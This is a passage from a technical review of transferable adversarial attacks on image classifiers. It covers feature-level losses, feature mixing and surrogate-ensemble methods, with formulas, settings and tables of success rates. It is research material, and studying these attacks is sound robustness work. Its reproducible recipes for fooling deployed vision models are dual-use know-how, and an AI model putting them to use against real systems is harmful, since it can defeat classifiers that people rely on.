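LTA shows that an attack does not need a feature-level loss to transfer well, even from a CNN to a ViT. This weakens the case that hidden layers are a uniquely good place to set the objective. Shared features may still matter, because a perturbation that changes a network's output must also change the hidden features that produce it. Cross-entropy may disrupt the shared features without targeting them when the decoder makes it hard to produce fine patterns that affect only the surrogate.

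On this view, FIA's masks and LTA's decoder reduce the same overfitting, the masks by affecting which features the attack targets and the decoder by affecting which image changes it can easily make. P2FA's results also fit this view, since it disrupts ResNet-50's features very effectively and other CNNs probably share more of those features than ViT does.

A direct test would optimise both cross-entropy and FIA's loss through the same decoder, with the same input transformations and a strict limit on pixel changes. If FIA's loss still performed much better, the choice of features itself would matter. Shaar and colleagues compare complete attacks, so their results don't establish whether it does.

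## Using intermediate features to reach a chosen class

Pushing hidden features away from the true class is enough when any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must also push them towards the features of one particular class. FIA's weights, for example, come from the true class's logit, so lowering the weighted sum removes evidence for the true class, such as "goose", without adding any for the target, such as "fire truck".

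The Activation Attack (2019) tries to reach a target class by minimising the distance between the perturbed image's features and those of one photograph of that class. It had little success on ImageNet, and its results depended on the choice of photograph. Minimising this distance also copies the pose and background in the photograph, which are unrelated to its class. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) instead matches statistics of the two images' feature maps, which makes the position of each feature less important.

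### A classifier for each layer and class

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, replaced the single photograph with a learned model of the class's features. They froze the surrogate, chose a layer k, and trained a small neural network to distinguish one class's features at that layer from those of all other classes. This auxiliary classifier estimates $p_k(t \mid x)$, the probability that the features of image x at layer k belong to class t. Their Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) changes the image to raise that probability. The gradient passes through the auxiliary classifier and the surrogate's first k layers, and the attack does not use the surrogate's own class scores.

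One variant also lowers the probability of the original class. Another rewards any large change in the features:

$$\max_{x'} \; p_k(t \mid x') + \eta \, \frac{\|f_k(x') - f_k(x)\|_2}{\|f_k(x)\|_2} .$$

The main test used ten steps, the usual limit of 16/255 and randomly chosen target classes. It required 1,000 auxiliary classifiers for each surrogate. In this table, "error" means any wrong label and "target" means the chosen one:

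| Attack | DenseNet-121 to VGG-19, error | Target | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, error | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with momentum | 48.6% | 1.4% | 44.3% | 2.9% |
| FDA | 64.9% | 15.5% | 56.4% | 12.6% |
| FDA, lowering the original class | 91.9% | 21.7% | 87.3% | 15.9% |
| FDA, rewarding feature change | 81.2% | 29.0% | 82.6% | 24.3% |

Lowering the original class's probability causes the most errors, but rewarding changes in intermediate features produces the target class more often. Even then, most errors fall in classes other than the target.

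The feature-change term helps surprisingly much, given that its weight η is only one millionth. With a sign update, a term this small can matter only where the classifier's gradient has almost vanished. That may well happen here, because the attack uses binary cross-entropy on the auxiliary classifier, and the gradient of this loss, like that of ordinary cross-entropy, shrinks toward zero as the classifier's confidence grows. The feature-change term could then determine the sign of the update.

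The cross-entropy baseline was also weak. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 20 steps of cross-entropy with input transformations reached 26.9% targeted success when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, compared with 2.9% here. Neither this baseline nor FDA used input transformations, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show how much of FDA's advantage would remain in a stronger attack.

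### Following the target class through the network

Inkawhich and colleagues also used auxiliary classifiers to track what a perturbation does at each depth. They trained them throughout DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for ten classes, and defined the disruption at layer k as

$$D_k = p_k(t \mid x') - p_k(t \mid x) .$$

If the classifier at some layer gives the target class "hippo" a probability of 2% on the clean image and 75% on the perturbed one, the disruption is 0.73. Despite its name, disruption measures how much closer the features have moved to the target class, not how badly they have been damaged.

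Attacks on early layers caused high disruption in those layers, but it faded in deeper ones. The same images still caused many errors, so the early change must have grown as it passed through the network without staying aimed at the chosen class. Attacks on the output caused high disruption in the surrogate's last layers, but not necessarily in the target model's.

The attacks that transferred best caused high disruption throughout both networks. They used features from the end of the third of four blocks in DenseNet-121 and from just before the end of the third of four stages in ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues had found the third stage best in ResNet-18 for an untargeted attack. The attack directly raises disruption at the surrogate layer it uses, so the useful evidence is the disruption at other layers and in other networks.

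To explain why these layers work best, Inkawhich and colleagues compared the auxiliary classifiers' predictions with the surrogate's final output. Agreement was low in early layers and rose sharply just after the best layer for attack. They inferred that the last layers adapt to one network's way of classifying, and Wang, Guo and colleagues later made the same inference.

VGG-19 was a much worse surrogate. Its best layer gave an average targeted success rate of 2.3%, against 18% for ResNet-50 and 34% for DenseNet-121. Images made with it never caused disruption above about 40% in any layer of another network, while the other two surrogates reached about 80%. The classes were also less clearly separated in VGG-19's features, which may make it harder to target just one. With only three surrogates, this pattern is no more than suggestive.

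### Adding layers and cross-entropy

An image can resemble the target class in the middle of the surrogate and still get a different label at the output. A follow-up by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, found that disruption from FDA dropped sharply in the last few layers. They therefore summed the FDA objective over up to five layers and added ordinary cross-entropy on the surrogate's output. These results are from ResNet-50, again with ten steps:

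| Attack | DenseNet-121, error | DenseNet-121, target | VGG-16, target | MobileNet-v2, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.7% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| FDA, one layer | 90.3% | 19.4% | 13.6% | 7.1% |
| FDA, five layers | 94.2% | 38.6% | 31.0% | 15.1% |
| FDA, one layer, with cross-entropy | 84.4% | 40.3% | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| FDA, five layers, with cross-entropy | 90.9% | 57.9% | 43.5% | 22.9% |

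Adding cross-entropy to the one-layer attack doubles its targeted success on DenseNet-121, although cross-entropy alone almost never reaches the target class. The addition works by increasing disruption in the final layers of both networks, where FDA was weak. It also lowers the overall error rate from 90.3% to 84.4%, so improving a targeted attack can make it less effective as an untargeted one.

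The five layers came from a search on separate images with DenseNet-121 as the target model, which may slightly inflate the DenseNet-121 results. The results in the other columns use the same layers and show similar proportional gains. An attacker could run the same search with two models of their own.

The benefit of adding cross-entropy depends on the surrogate and target having the same classes. Inkawhich and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes to attack two DenseNet-121s that they had trained on different sets of 15 broad categories. The hidden features still carried over, and the five-layer attack succeeded on 45.5% of attempts against each target. Adding cross-entropy cut this to 36.3% and 37.5%. The researchers suggest that the decision boundaries of the two tasks were too different for the surrogate's to be useful.

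Another of their tests started from random noise with no limit on the perturbation, so there was no original object to suppress. After 200 steps on ResNet-50, cross-entropy alone produced the target class on DenseNet-121 10.1% of the time, and adding FDA on four layers raised this to 65.8%. In Zhao and colleagues' similar test, apparently with input transformations, the logit loss reached 84.1%, so a well-optimised output loss can match FDA here without auxiliary classifiers. FDA needs 5,000 such classifiers to cover every ImageNet class at five layers, along with the training images.

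### Matching an image with its crop

*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* starts by examining how perturbations work on images they were not made for. A perturbation is highly universal if it also produces the target class on many of these images. Attacks with momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing gave more universal perturbations than plain I-FGSM, and they also transfer better. This does not establish that universality causes transfer, because the same additions could improve both.

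The attack encourages this property using a single image. At each step it cuts out a random region covering a tenth of the clean image, enlarges it to full size, and adds the same perturbation δ to both the whole image x and the enlarged crop c. It then minimises

$$J(x+\delta, t) + J(c+\delta, t) - \lambda \cos\big(f_k(x+\delta),\, f_k(c+\delta)\big) ,$$

where J is cross-entropy or the logit loss. The last term makes the hidden features of the two images more alike. Since the pictures differ and the perturbation is the same, the easiest way to increase the similarity is for the perturbation's own features to dominate. The similarity term contains no information about the target class, which enters only through J.

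With cross-entropy, the crop alone raised average targeted success over four surrogates from 9.8% to 10.9%, and adding the similarity term raised it to 15.6%. The full method needs many steps. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it was behind plain cross-entropy after 20 steps (6.2% against 27.1%) but ahead after 300 (54.2% against 44.3%).

The similarity term has a weight of only 0.001, but it may help for the same reason as FDA's tiny feature-change term. As the cross-entropy gradient fades, the similarity term has more influence on the direction of each step. The paper also reports that its method keeps the gradient from vanishing under cross-entropy, which fits this explanation. The method may help the logit loss less because that loss's gradient never fades and the logit can grow without limit. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, the method raised the success rate from 10.6% to 32.4%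 with cross-entropy, but only from 38.1% to 45.2% with the logit loss.

### Fine-tuning a finished perturbation

An attacker can also avoid training classifiers by running an ordinary targeted attack first, then adjusting the result in feature space. The image from the first attack already contains features that the surrogate associates with the target class, so the attacker can measure which of them matter.

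Zeng, Chen and Peng, in *TA feature FT*, the notes to their code, describe feature-space fine-tuning as an add-on to an existing attack. It adapts FIA's averaged gradients. Let $x^a$ be the finished adversarial image, $\Delta_t(x^a)$ the importance of each feature for the target class on that image, and $\Delta_y(x)$ its importance for the true class on the clean image. The attack then maximises

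$$\sum_j \big[\Delta_t(x^a) - \beta\, \Delta_y(x)\big]_j \, f_{k,j}(x') ,$$

with β set to 0.2. This strengthens features that support the target class and, with less weight, weakens those that support the original one.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* adds a step that averages successive fine-tuned images, giving each one 0.8 times the weight of the next. These images tended to move around the edge of a region where the loss was low and fairly flat, and the averaging was meant to get closer to the middle. If every image is within the perturbation limit, their normalised average is too.

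They compared three kinds of fine-tuning, including a targeted version of Huang and colleagues' intermediate-level attack, which pushes the features further in the direction that the finished perturbation has already moved them. The fine-tuned attacks had 160 ordinary steps and ten more in feature space, and the others had 200 ordinary steps. The column headings give the starting loss:

| Fine-tuning | DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, cross-entropy | Same pair, logit | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | Same pair, logit |
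|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 37.1% | 44.9% | 70.0% |
| Intermediate-level | 27.6% | 49.7% | 61.9% | 73.5% |
| Feature-space | 34.8% | 49.3% | 60.4% | 75.3% |
| Feature-space, averaged | 50.3% | 53.2% | 66.3% | 78.6% |

From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, averaged fine-tuning more than quadruples the success of cross-entropy and almost removes its disadvantage against the logit loss. But the effect depends on the models. Between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, cross-entropy still trails the logit loss by 12 points. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50, cross-entropy rises only from 0.3% to 5.9%, while the logit loss reaches 16.9%.

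Averaging may not be the only cause of the increase from 34.8% to 50.3%. The averaged method also masks whole patches instead of single pixels when it computes importance, and smooths the importance weights so that neighbouring positions get similar values.

Fine-tuning does not always help either. When the surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, fine-tuning in feature space without averaging lowered the logit attack's success on DenseNet-121 from 78.6% to 76.0%. With averaging, the success rate was only 79.3%.

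### Mixing features under an output loss

Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) also changes hidden features, but in a different sense. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, store the hidden features of a batch of clean images. During the attack, they blend these into the perturbed image's features at randomly chosen deeper layers:

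$$f' = (1-\alpha) \odot f_k(x') + \alpha \odot f_k(c) .$$

Here c is a clean image, either the original or another from the batch, α contains a random mixing ratio between 0 and 0.75 for each channel, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. The surrogate computes its output from the blended features, and the attack minimises the plain logit loss on that output.

CFM's loss has no term that defines what the hidden features should look like. When α is zero, CFM reduces to the ordinary logit attack. FDA and feature-space fine-tuning have nothing to optimise without their hidden-layer terms, unless the attacker has added an output loss. CFM therefore regularises the surrogate, much as random resizing varies the image. Self-universality combines a classification loss with a feature-level term, which places it between these two approaches.

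Byun and colleagues describe the mixing as competition. The original image's clean features pull the prediction back towards the true class, and another image's features pull it towards a different class, so the perturbation has to rely on a wider range of features to win. When c is the original image x, the formula becomes

$$f' = f_k(x) + (1-\alpha) \odot \big(f_k(x') - f_k(x)\big) ,$$

which means that mixing simply weakens the perturbation's effect by a random amount in each channel. This alone gives much of the benefit. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average success on ten difficult target models was 41.0% without mixing, 55.7% with only the original image's features and 61.9% with the full method. Using perturbed features from other images in the batch instead of clean ones still gave 59.2%, so it matters less that the features are clean.

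Two later methods change the mixing step. One is truncated feature mixing, from *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*. It treats a clean feature map as a matrix of channels and positions, and uses singular value decomposition to remove the largest component before mixing. This is meant to discard the part most closely tied to the surrogate's prediction. The paper combines the method with the logit loss in one version and normalised cross-entropy in another.

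Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, published at a conference in 2025, add small learned disturbances to the features before mixing. The image changes to lower the logit loss, while the disturbances change to raise it:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\Delta} \; L_{logit}\big(f(x'; \Delta), t\big) .$$

Here Δ is the set of disturbances at all the chosen layers. One backward pass gives the gradients for both the image and the disturbances, so attacking an image takes 1.54 seconds, compared with 1.39 for CFM. The attacker uses the disturbances in the surrogate during the attack and discards them afterwards.

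All three papers used 300 steps on the same 1,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate here. The CNN averages leave out ResNet-50 itself:

| Mixing | Loss | Nine other CNNs, average | Five transformers, average | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Logit | 44.0% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| CFM | Logit | 72.0% | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Truncated | Logit | 72.9% | 22.6% | 4.4% |
| Truncated | Normalised cross-entropy | 78.5% | 25.1% | 4.5% |
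| Feature tuning | Logit | 75.1% | 26.7% | 5.9% |
| Feature tuning, two copies of the surrogate | Logit | 77.4% | 29.8% | 6.8% |

Adding CFM makes by far the largest difference, with the loss unchanged. Truncation then adds less than a percentage point on average, and the new loss adds more than five on CNNs. Truncation helps more when Inception-v3 is the surrogate. It raises the average there on the five transformers and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 8.9% to 12.4%, and the new loss adds only 0.7 points. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of truncation, because CFM also mixes features in the fully connected layers and the truncated version does not.

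Too much mixing makes the surrogate inaccurate. When Liang and colleagues applied it at every eligible layer, the surrogate classified only 3.8% of clean images correctly, and the attack almost always failed. With the learned disturbances alone, accuracy on clean images was 65.3%. The method works best when each layer has a 10% chance of mixing at each step.

### Comparing like with like

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues lists CFM under "Advanced Objective Function", along with the logit loss and feature-space fine-tuning. It lists self-universality under input transformations. But it classifies an untargeted method that also mixes in clean features, at high layers, as a change to the surrogate model. Classifying CFM as an objective could lead readers to credit hidden-layer losses with gains that come from varying the surrogate.

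Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing each attack with and without fine-tuning, such as cross-entropy with fine-tuning against cross-entropy alone, because fine-tuning depends mainly on the attack it starts from. It makes sense to compare feature mixing the same way, because the starting attacks differ so much. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the logit loss without any feature method reaches 9.1% in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* and 30.7% in Byun and colleagues' main comparison. Most of that difference comes from a stronger form of random resizing. Averaged fine-tuning raises the first figure by 9.6 points, and CFM raises the second by 34.8.

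Those gains still don't show which method is better, because the two methods start from different attacks. Liang and colleagues left intermediate-level attacks out of their tests, arguing that FIA needs the true label and that the intermediate-level attack needs a finished adversarial image. Feature-space fine-tuning avoids the first requirement by using importance weights for the target class, and meets the second with the output of an ordinary targeted attack. That attack could use feature mixing, so an attacker could combine the two methods.

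## Attacking several surrogate models at once

Feature mixing varies the internal features of a single surrogate, while an ensemble attack uses several separately trained networks. How the attacker combines their outputs determines how much each network influences an attack step.

### What the attacker averages

Let $p_t^{(i)}$ be the probability that surrogate i gives the target class, and $z^{(i)}$ its logits. With n surrogates, cross-entropy can take three forms:

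$$L_{prob} = -\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_t^{(i)}, \qquad L_{logit} = -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z^{(i)}\Big)_t, \qquad L_{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_t^{(i)} .$$

Suppose there are two surrogates and only two classes, the target and a rival. On network A, the target is already 2 logits ahead, so its $p_t$ is 0.88. On network B, it is 4 logits behind, so its $p_t$ is 0.02. Raising one colour value by one unit raises A's margin by 3 and lowers B's by 2. Raising a second colour value by one unit raises A's margin by 2 and lowers B's by 3. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the target's margin on each network, and which way the two colour values move as a result.

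| Averaged quantity | Push on A | Push on B | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.117 | 0.020 | Up | Up |
| Logits | 0.366 | 0.366 | Up | Down |
| Losses | 0.060 | 0.491 | Down | Down |

Averaging probabilities gives more weight to A, because B's probability is so small that it hardly affects the average. Averaging losses gives more weight to B, because A's gradient has nearly vanished. With a single surrogate, the small gradient would not matter, because the sign update discards magnitude. In an ensemble, the relative size of the gradients still matters, because it determines the sign of the combined gradient where the networks disagree.

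In an untargeted attack, the weighting is reversed. The cross-entropy gradient grows as the true class loses probability, so averaging the losses gives more weight to the network that the image already fools.

For the logit loss and relative cross-entropy, averaging losses is equivalent to averaging logits, since both losses are sums of logits. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, credit earlier work with finding that averaging logits transfers best. But a network with larger logits usually has larger gradients too, so averaging logits gives it more influence on the attack.

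### When agreement among surrogates carries over

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, treat the surrogates as a sample from all possible classifiers, so the surrogates play the role of training examples in the earlier analogy. The attacker wants to minimise the average loss over all classifiers but can compute it only on the sample. If the $n$ surrogates are drawn independently, the perturbation approaches the ideal one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and its excess average loss over all classifiers shrinks as $1/n$.

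In practice, surrogates are not independent. Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogates were all trained on ImageNet, so the theorem does not strictly apply. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) derives an upper bound on the transfer error that tightens with more surrogates, simpler surrogates, and less dependence between their parameters.

A simple calculation shows how much dependence can matter. Suppose each surrogate's gradient at a pixel is a useful part, common to all classifiers, plus an error with variance σ², and any two surrogates' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

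$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big) .$$

Four surrogates cut the variance by 75% if their errors are independent, but by only 30% if the correlation between errors is 0.6. At that correlation, no number of surrogates could cut it by more than 40%. Three CNNs may agree about a pixel because of something specific to CNNs, and that agreement helps against a fourth CNN but may be useless against a ViT.

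Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, varied the mix of surrogate models on CIFAR-10, using untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 20 steps. These are some of their results for a plain, equally weighted ensemble. BiT-50 is a variant of ResNet-50.

| Surrogates | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | DeiT-Base | Swin-Small |
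|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50 | 52.9% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 21.0% |
| The same with ViT-Tiny | 61.7% | 9.6% | 18.6% | 39.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, DeiT-Tiny, Swin-Tiny | 52.7% | 38.8% | 71.6% | 99.0% |
| The same with ResNet-18 | 66.8% | 21.2% | 47.8% | 94.5% |

Adding one small transformer to the three CNNs roughly doubles success against the transformers and also helps against ResNet-50. Adding a CNN to the three transformers helps against ResNet-50 but nearly halves success against ViT-Base, so a larger and more varied ensemble can be worse against a particular target. The three transformer surrogates also have an advantage against the transformer targets, because they include a smaller model from the same family as each transformer target in the table.

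When Chen, Yin and colleagues added the CNN BiT-50 to an ensemble of ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and ViT-Tiny, success rose from 5.1% to 9.6% on ViT-Base and from 21.7% to 39.1% on Swin-Small. This result is a counterexample to their conclusion that extra CNNs do not raise success on transformers.

### The loss inside an ensemble

More surrogates do not make the choice of loss unimportant. Zhang and colleagues repeated their targeted attacks with DenseNet-121 as a second surrogate beside ResNet-50, keeping the same additions to I-FGSM:

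| Target model | Surrogates | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 26.5% | 37.2% | 59.8% |
| VGG-16 | Both | 54.9% | 48.7% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | 41.3% | 53.7% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Both | 66.6% | 65.5% | 86.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | ResNet-50 | 10.6% | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Both | 23.5% | 24.2% | 50.1% |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 3.4% | 6.7% | 9.3% |
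| Inception-v3 | Both | 14.9% | 14.9% | 30.7% |

Against VGG-16, relative cross-entropy with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate does better than ordinary cross-entropy with both surrogates. Adding the second surrogate moves ordinary cross-entropy from 11 points behind the Poincaré and triplet loss to 6 points ahead on VGG-16. On the other three target models, the two losses end up about level. The reversal on VGG-16 also depends on the rest of the attack. In plain I-FGSM with both surrogates, the Poincaré and triplet loss stays ahead of ordinary cross-entropy there, by 5.3% to 2.2%, and relative cross-entropy reaches 16.2%.

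With cross-entropy, attacking both surrogates at once succeeds on more images than the two separate attacks could combined. DenseNet-121 alone reaches 10.9% on VGG-16, so the separate attacks would together cover at most 37.4% of the images, even if they never succeeded on the same one. The joint attack succeeds on 54.9%, so on at least one image in six it works where both separate attacks fail.

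The weighting in the two-network example may explain the reversal. If the attacker averages losses, cross-entropy's shrinking gradient gives more weight to the surrogate that is not yet fooled, while the Poincaré loss's growing gradient may give more weight to the one that already is. Nobody has tested this explanation here, and it does not account for why the order stays the same in the plain attack.

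In their supplementary test on ViT and MLP-Mixer, Zhang and colleagues label the two sets of results S and E, which probably stand for a single surrogate and an ensemble. If so, the relative loss's rise from 28% to 49% on ViT-Base comes at least partly from the extra surrogates, and momentum and input transformations may not be responsible for it.

Weng and colleagues ran a stricter test with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. They attacked three of these at a time, weighted equally, and used the fourth as the target, so no surrogate shared the target's architecture. The Poincaré and triplet loss did worst, plain cross-entropy was also weak, and both a temperature of 5 and the adaptive margin beat the logit loss. The temperature of 5 did better than its poor results on VGG-16 alone would suggest, given that VGG-16 was a surrogate in three of the four ensembles.

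### Conflicting gradients and unequal weights

Chen, Yin and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between different networks' gradients is lower when their architectures are less similar. Where one surrogate's gradient is positive and another's is negative, their plain average takes the sign of the larger one or is close to zero. Several methods try to improve on plain averaging.

**SVRE**, from *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021), borrows a technique for training networks with less noisy gradients. At each step, the attacker computes the average gradient g at the current image x. A short inner loop then picks one surrogate k at a time and moves a trial image $\tilde x$ along

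$$\nabla L_k(\tilde x) - \nabla L_k(x) + g .$$

At the start of the loop, $\tilde x$ equals x, so the first two terms cancel and the direction is g. Later, surrogate k contributes only the change in its gradient, which usually varies less between networks than the gradient itself. With four CNNs as surrogates and gradient smoothing, SVRE beat a plain ensemble by 17.3 points on average against three adversarially trained networks.

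SVRE's results elsewhere are inconsistent. In Chen, Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with momentum, it averaged 23.0%, against 37.1% for the plain ensemble. In Cao and colleagues' ImageNet attacks on transformers, also with momentum, it reached 95.1% on LeViT, against 69.0% for the plain ensemble. The two studies used different step sizes, perturbation limits and surrogates, so the cause of the inconsistency is unclear.

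**AdaEA**, Chen, Yin and colleagues' own method, gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients work on the others. For each surrogate i, it takes a trial step along that surrogate's gradient and records the loss $s_{k,i}$ this causes on every other surrogate k. It compares these with $s_{k,k}$, the loss on k after a step along k's own gradient:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}} ,$$

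where K is the number of surrogates and β is 10. A softmax over the values of ρ gives the weights. With two surrogates and ratios of 0.9 and 0.7, the values are 9 and 7, and the first surrogate gets 88% of the weight. A filter also looks at each pixel's gradient as a vector over the three colour channels. If the surrogates' vectors point in sufficiently opposed directions (an average cosine of −0.3 or less), AdaEA sets the gradient there to zero.

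On CIFAR-10, with two CNNs and two transformers as surrogates, the filter alone raised success on transformers from 23.9% to 47.6%, the weights alone raised it to 40.2%, and the two together raised it to 49.7%. AdaEA also largely removed the damage from adding ResNet-18 to the three transformers, reaching 44.5% on ViT-Base compared with 21.2% for the plain ensemble. On ImageNet, however, AdaEA averaged 49.4% over eight target models, only 3 points above the plain ensemble's 46.4%, and almost all of that gain came from the transformer targets.

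**The Common Weakness Attack** (CWA) looks for a perturbation that lies near a good solution for every surrogate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, write $p_i$ for the low point of model i's loss nearest to the image x and approximate the loss around it by

$$L(f_i(p_i)) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i) ,$$

where the matrix $H_i$ describes the curvature. The second term is small if the loss is flat around $p_i$ or if x is close to it. Assuming that curvature and distance are uncorrelated, they bound the average of this term by the product of the average curvature and the average squared distance, then try to reduce each.

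For flatness, CWA first takes a small step that makes the attack worse and computes its next gradients from there. For closeness, it visits the surrogates in turn, taking a small step on each, and uses the total displacement as the update. The order of events matters here. The second network's gradient comes from an image that the first network's step has already moved. With two networks, gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and steps of size β, averaging over both orders gives approximately

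$$g_1 + g_2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\,(g_1 \cdot g_2) .$$

Moving against this direction lowers both losses and increases the dot product of the two gradients. CWA rescales each gradient to the same length, so it encourages a smaller angle between them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used four ordinary ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained XCiT transformer as surrogates. Against ViT, the sequential steps alone raised the untargeted success rate by almost 30 points over the momentum attack with averaged logits. They attribute this gain to XCiT, the only surrogate similar to ViT, because the ResNets would otherwise overwhelm its contribution. CWA needs twice as much computation per iteration as the momentum attack, but it still outperformed it with half as many iterations.

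### Sampling surrogates from a posterior

An attacker with only one architecture can still build an ensemble by varying its weights. Bayesian statistics treats the weights w as uncertain after training on data D and describes them by a posterior distribution, $p(w \mid D)$, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. The attacker draws S sets of weights and averages the loss over them:

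$$\min_{x'} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L\big(f_{w_s}(x'), t\big), \qquad w_s \sim p(w \mid D) .$$

The exact posterior is impractical to compute for a large network, so the attacker samples weights from an approximation, such as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Li, Guo and colleagues, who also proposed ILPD, argue for this approach in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023).

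The draws should agree on what the data determine and differ where one particular training run was arbitrary, so averaging them removes some overfitting to that run. But they share an architecture and a training set, and no number of draws averages out errors that come from those. Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that variants made from an existing surrogate are usually less effective than ordinary, separate surrogates. (The predictions of successive layers inside one ViT can serve as an ensemble as well.)

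### An ensemble of transformers

Cao and colleagues built their ensemble from ViT, PiT, a distilled version of DeiT, and the hybrid Visformer. ViT-EnsembleAttack makes three randomised variants of each:

- One drops attention heads at random. A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer.
- Another multiplies the attention scores by random factors.
- The last shuffles the features in the fully connected blocks and mixes them with the originals.

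To choose how much randomness to use, the method attacks each variant on its own and measures success on the other three original surrogates. Bayesian optimisation then searches for the best settings. This is a realistic way to tune an attack because it works without using the target models.

The main attack runs two random passes through each of the 12 variants at every step. It weights the surrogates in proportion to $(L_{max}/L_i)^2$, where $L_i$ is surrogate i's loss, so a surrogate with a quarter of the largest loss gets 16 times the weight of the surrogate with the largest loss. This counteracts the bias of loss averaging toward surrogates with large losses in untargeted attacks. With equal weights, Visformer had the largest loss and the images fooled it almost every time, but they fooled ViT and DeiT less than 80% of the time. The attack takes ten steps and triples the usual step size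 from 1.6/255 to 4.8/255.

Cao and colleagues compared it with SVRE, AdaEA and SMER, a method from 2024 that learns its ensemble weights by reinforcement learning. These are untargeted success rates with plain I-FGSM as the base attack:

| Method | LeViT | ConViT | Inception-v3 | ResNet-v2-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 48.6% | 61.4% | 38.8% | 34.6% |
| AdaEA | 61.0% | 84.8% | 47.4% | 40.8% |
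| SVRE | 74.3% | 92.9% | 63.3% | 54.9% |
| SMER | 78.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 58.4% |
| ViT-EnsembleAttack | 95.4% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 84.6% |

Cao and colleagues put its average success on the CNN group at 88.3% over all four base attacks, 15.3 points above SMER. That group includes adversarially trained networks and a hybrid, MobileViTv2. The individual results for MobileViTv2 are unusable because they equal the average of the other seven columns in every row. Someone probably labelled a column of averages "MobileViTv2" by mistake.

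The step size explains a good part of the lead, as the ablation shows:

| Parts in use | Transformers | CNN group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 48.1% |
| Weights only | 78.6% | 52.6% |
| Larger steps only | 87.1% | 65.5% |
| Variants only | 93.4% | 78.8% |
| Variants and larger steps | 98.0% | 88.1% |
| All three | 98.4% | 88.3% |

Tripling the step size adds 17 points to the plain ensemble's score on both groups without extra computation. The competing methods kept the smaller steps. With those smaller steps, the variants alone score 78.8% on the CNN group, about 6 points above SMER. The reweighting adds almost nothing once the other two parts are in place, perhaps because larger steps already fool all the surrogates.

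The attack takes 2,670 seconds, nearly seven times as long as a plain ensemble (395 seconds) but less than SMER (7,574 seconds). Tuning the variants takes another 2,395 seconds but only has to be done once.

### More surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues took 64 networks, including CNNs, ViT and other transformers, and ran targeted attacks on random subsets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. They used 100 images, five target classes, a limit of 8/255 and 40 steps of cross-entropy with CWA and a frequency-based input transformation. The seven target models included Swin, ResNeXt and ConvNeXt, a CNN with some design features of transformers. For n surrogates, the success rate roughly followed

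$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log n + C .$$

Each doubling therefore adds the same number of percentage points. If success rose by 30 points between 1 and 64 surrogates, each of the six doublings would add 5 points, and the last would require 32 extra networks. The pattern must eventually end because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In untargeted attacks, the researchers had to lower the perturbation limit to 2/255 to see the trend, because success otherwise reached its maximum too soon.

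They report that α depended on the target model's architecture, while C also varied with the target class and other settings. With few surrogates, success varied widely depending on which networks were in the subset. Larger random subsets were also more varied, so the experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of variety. The formula is an empirical fit that the theorem about independent surrogates does not predict.

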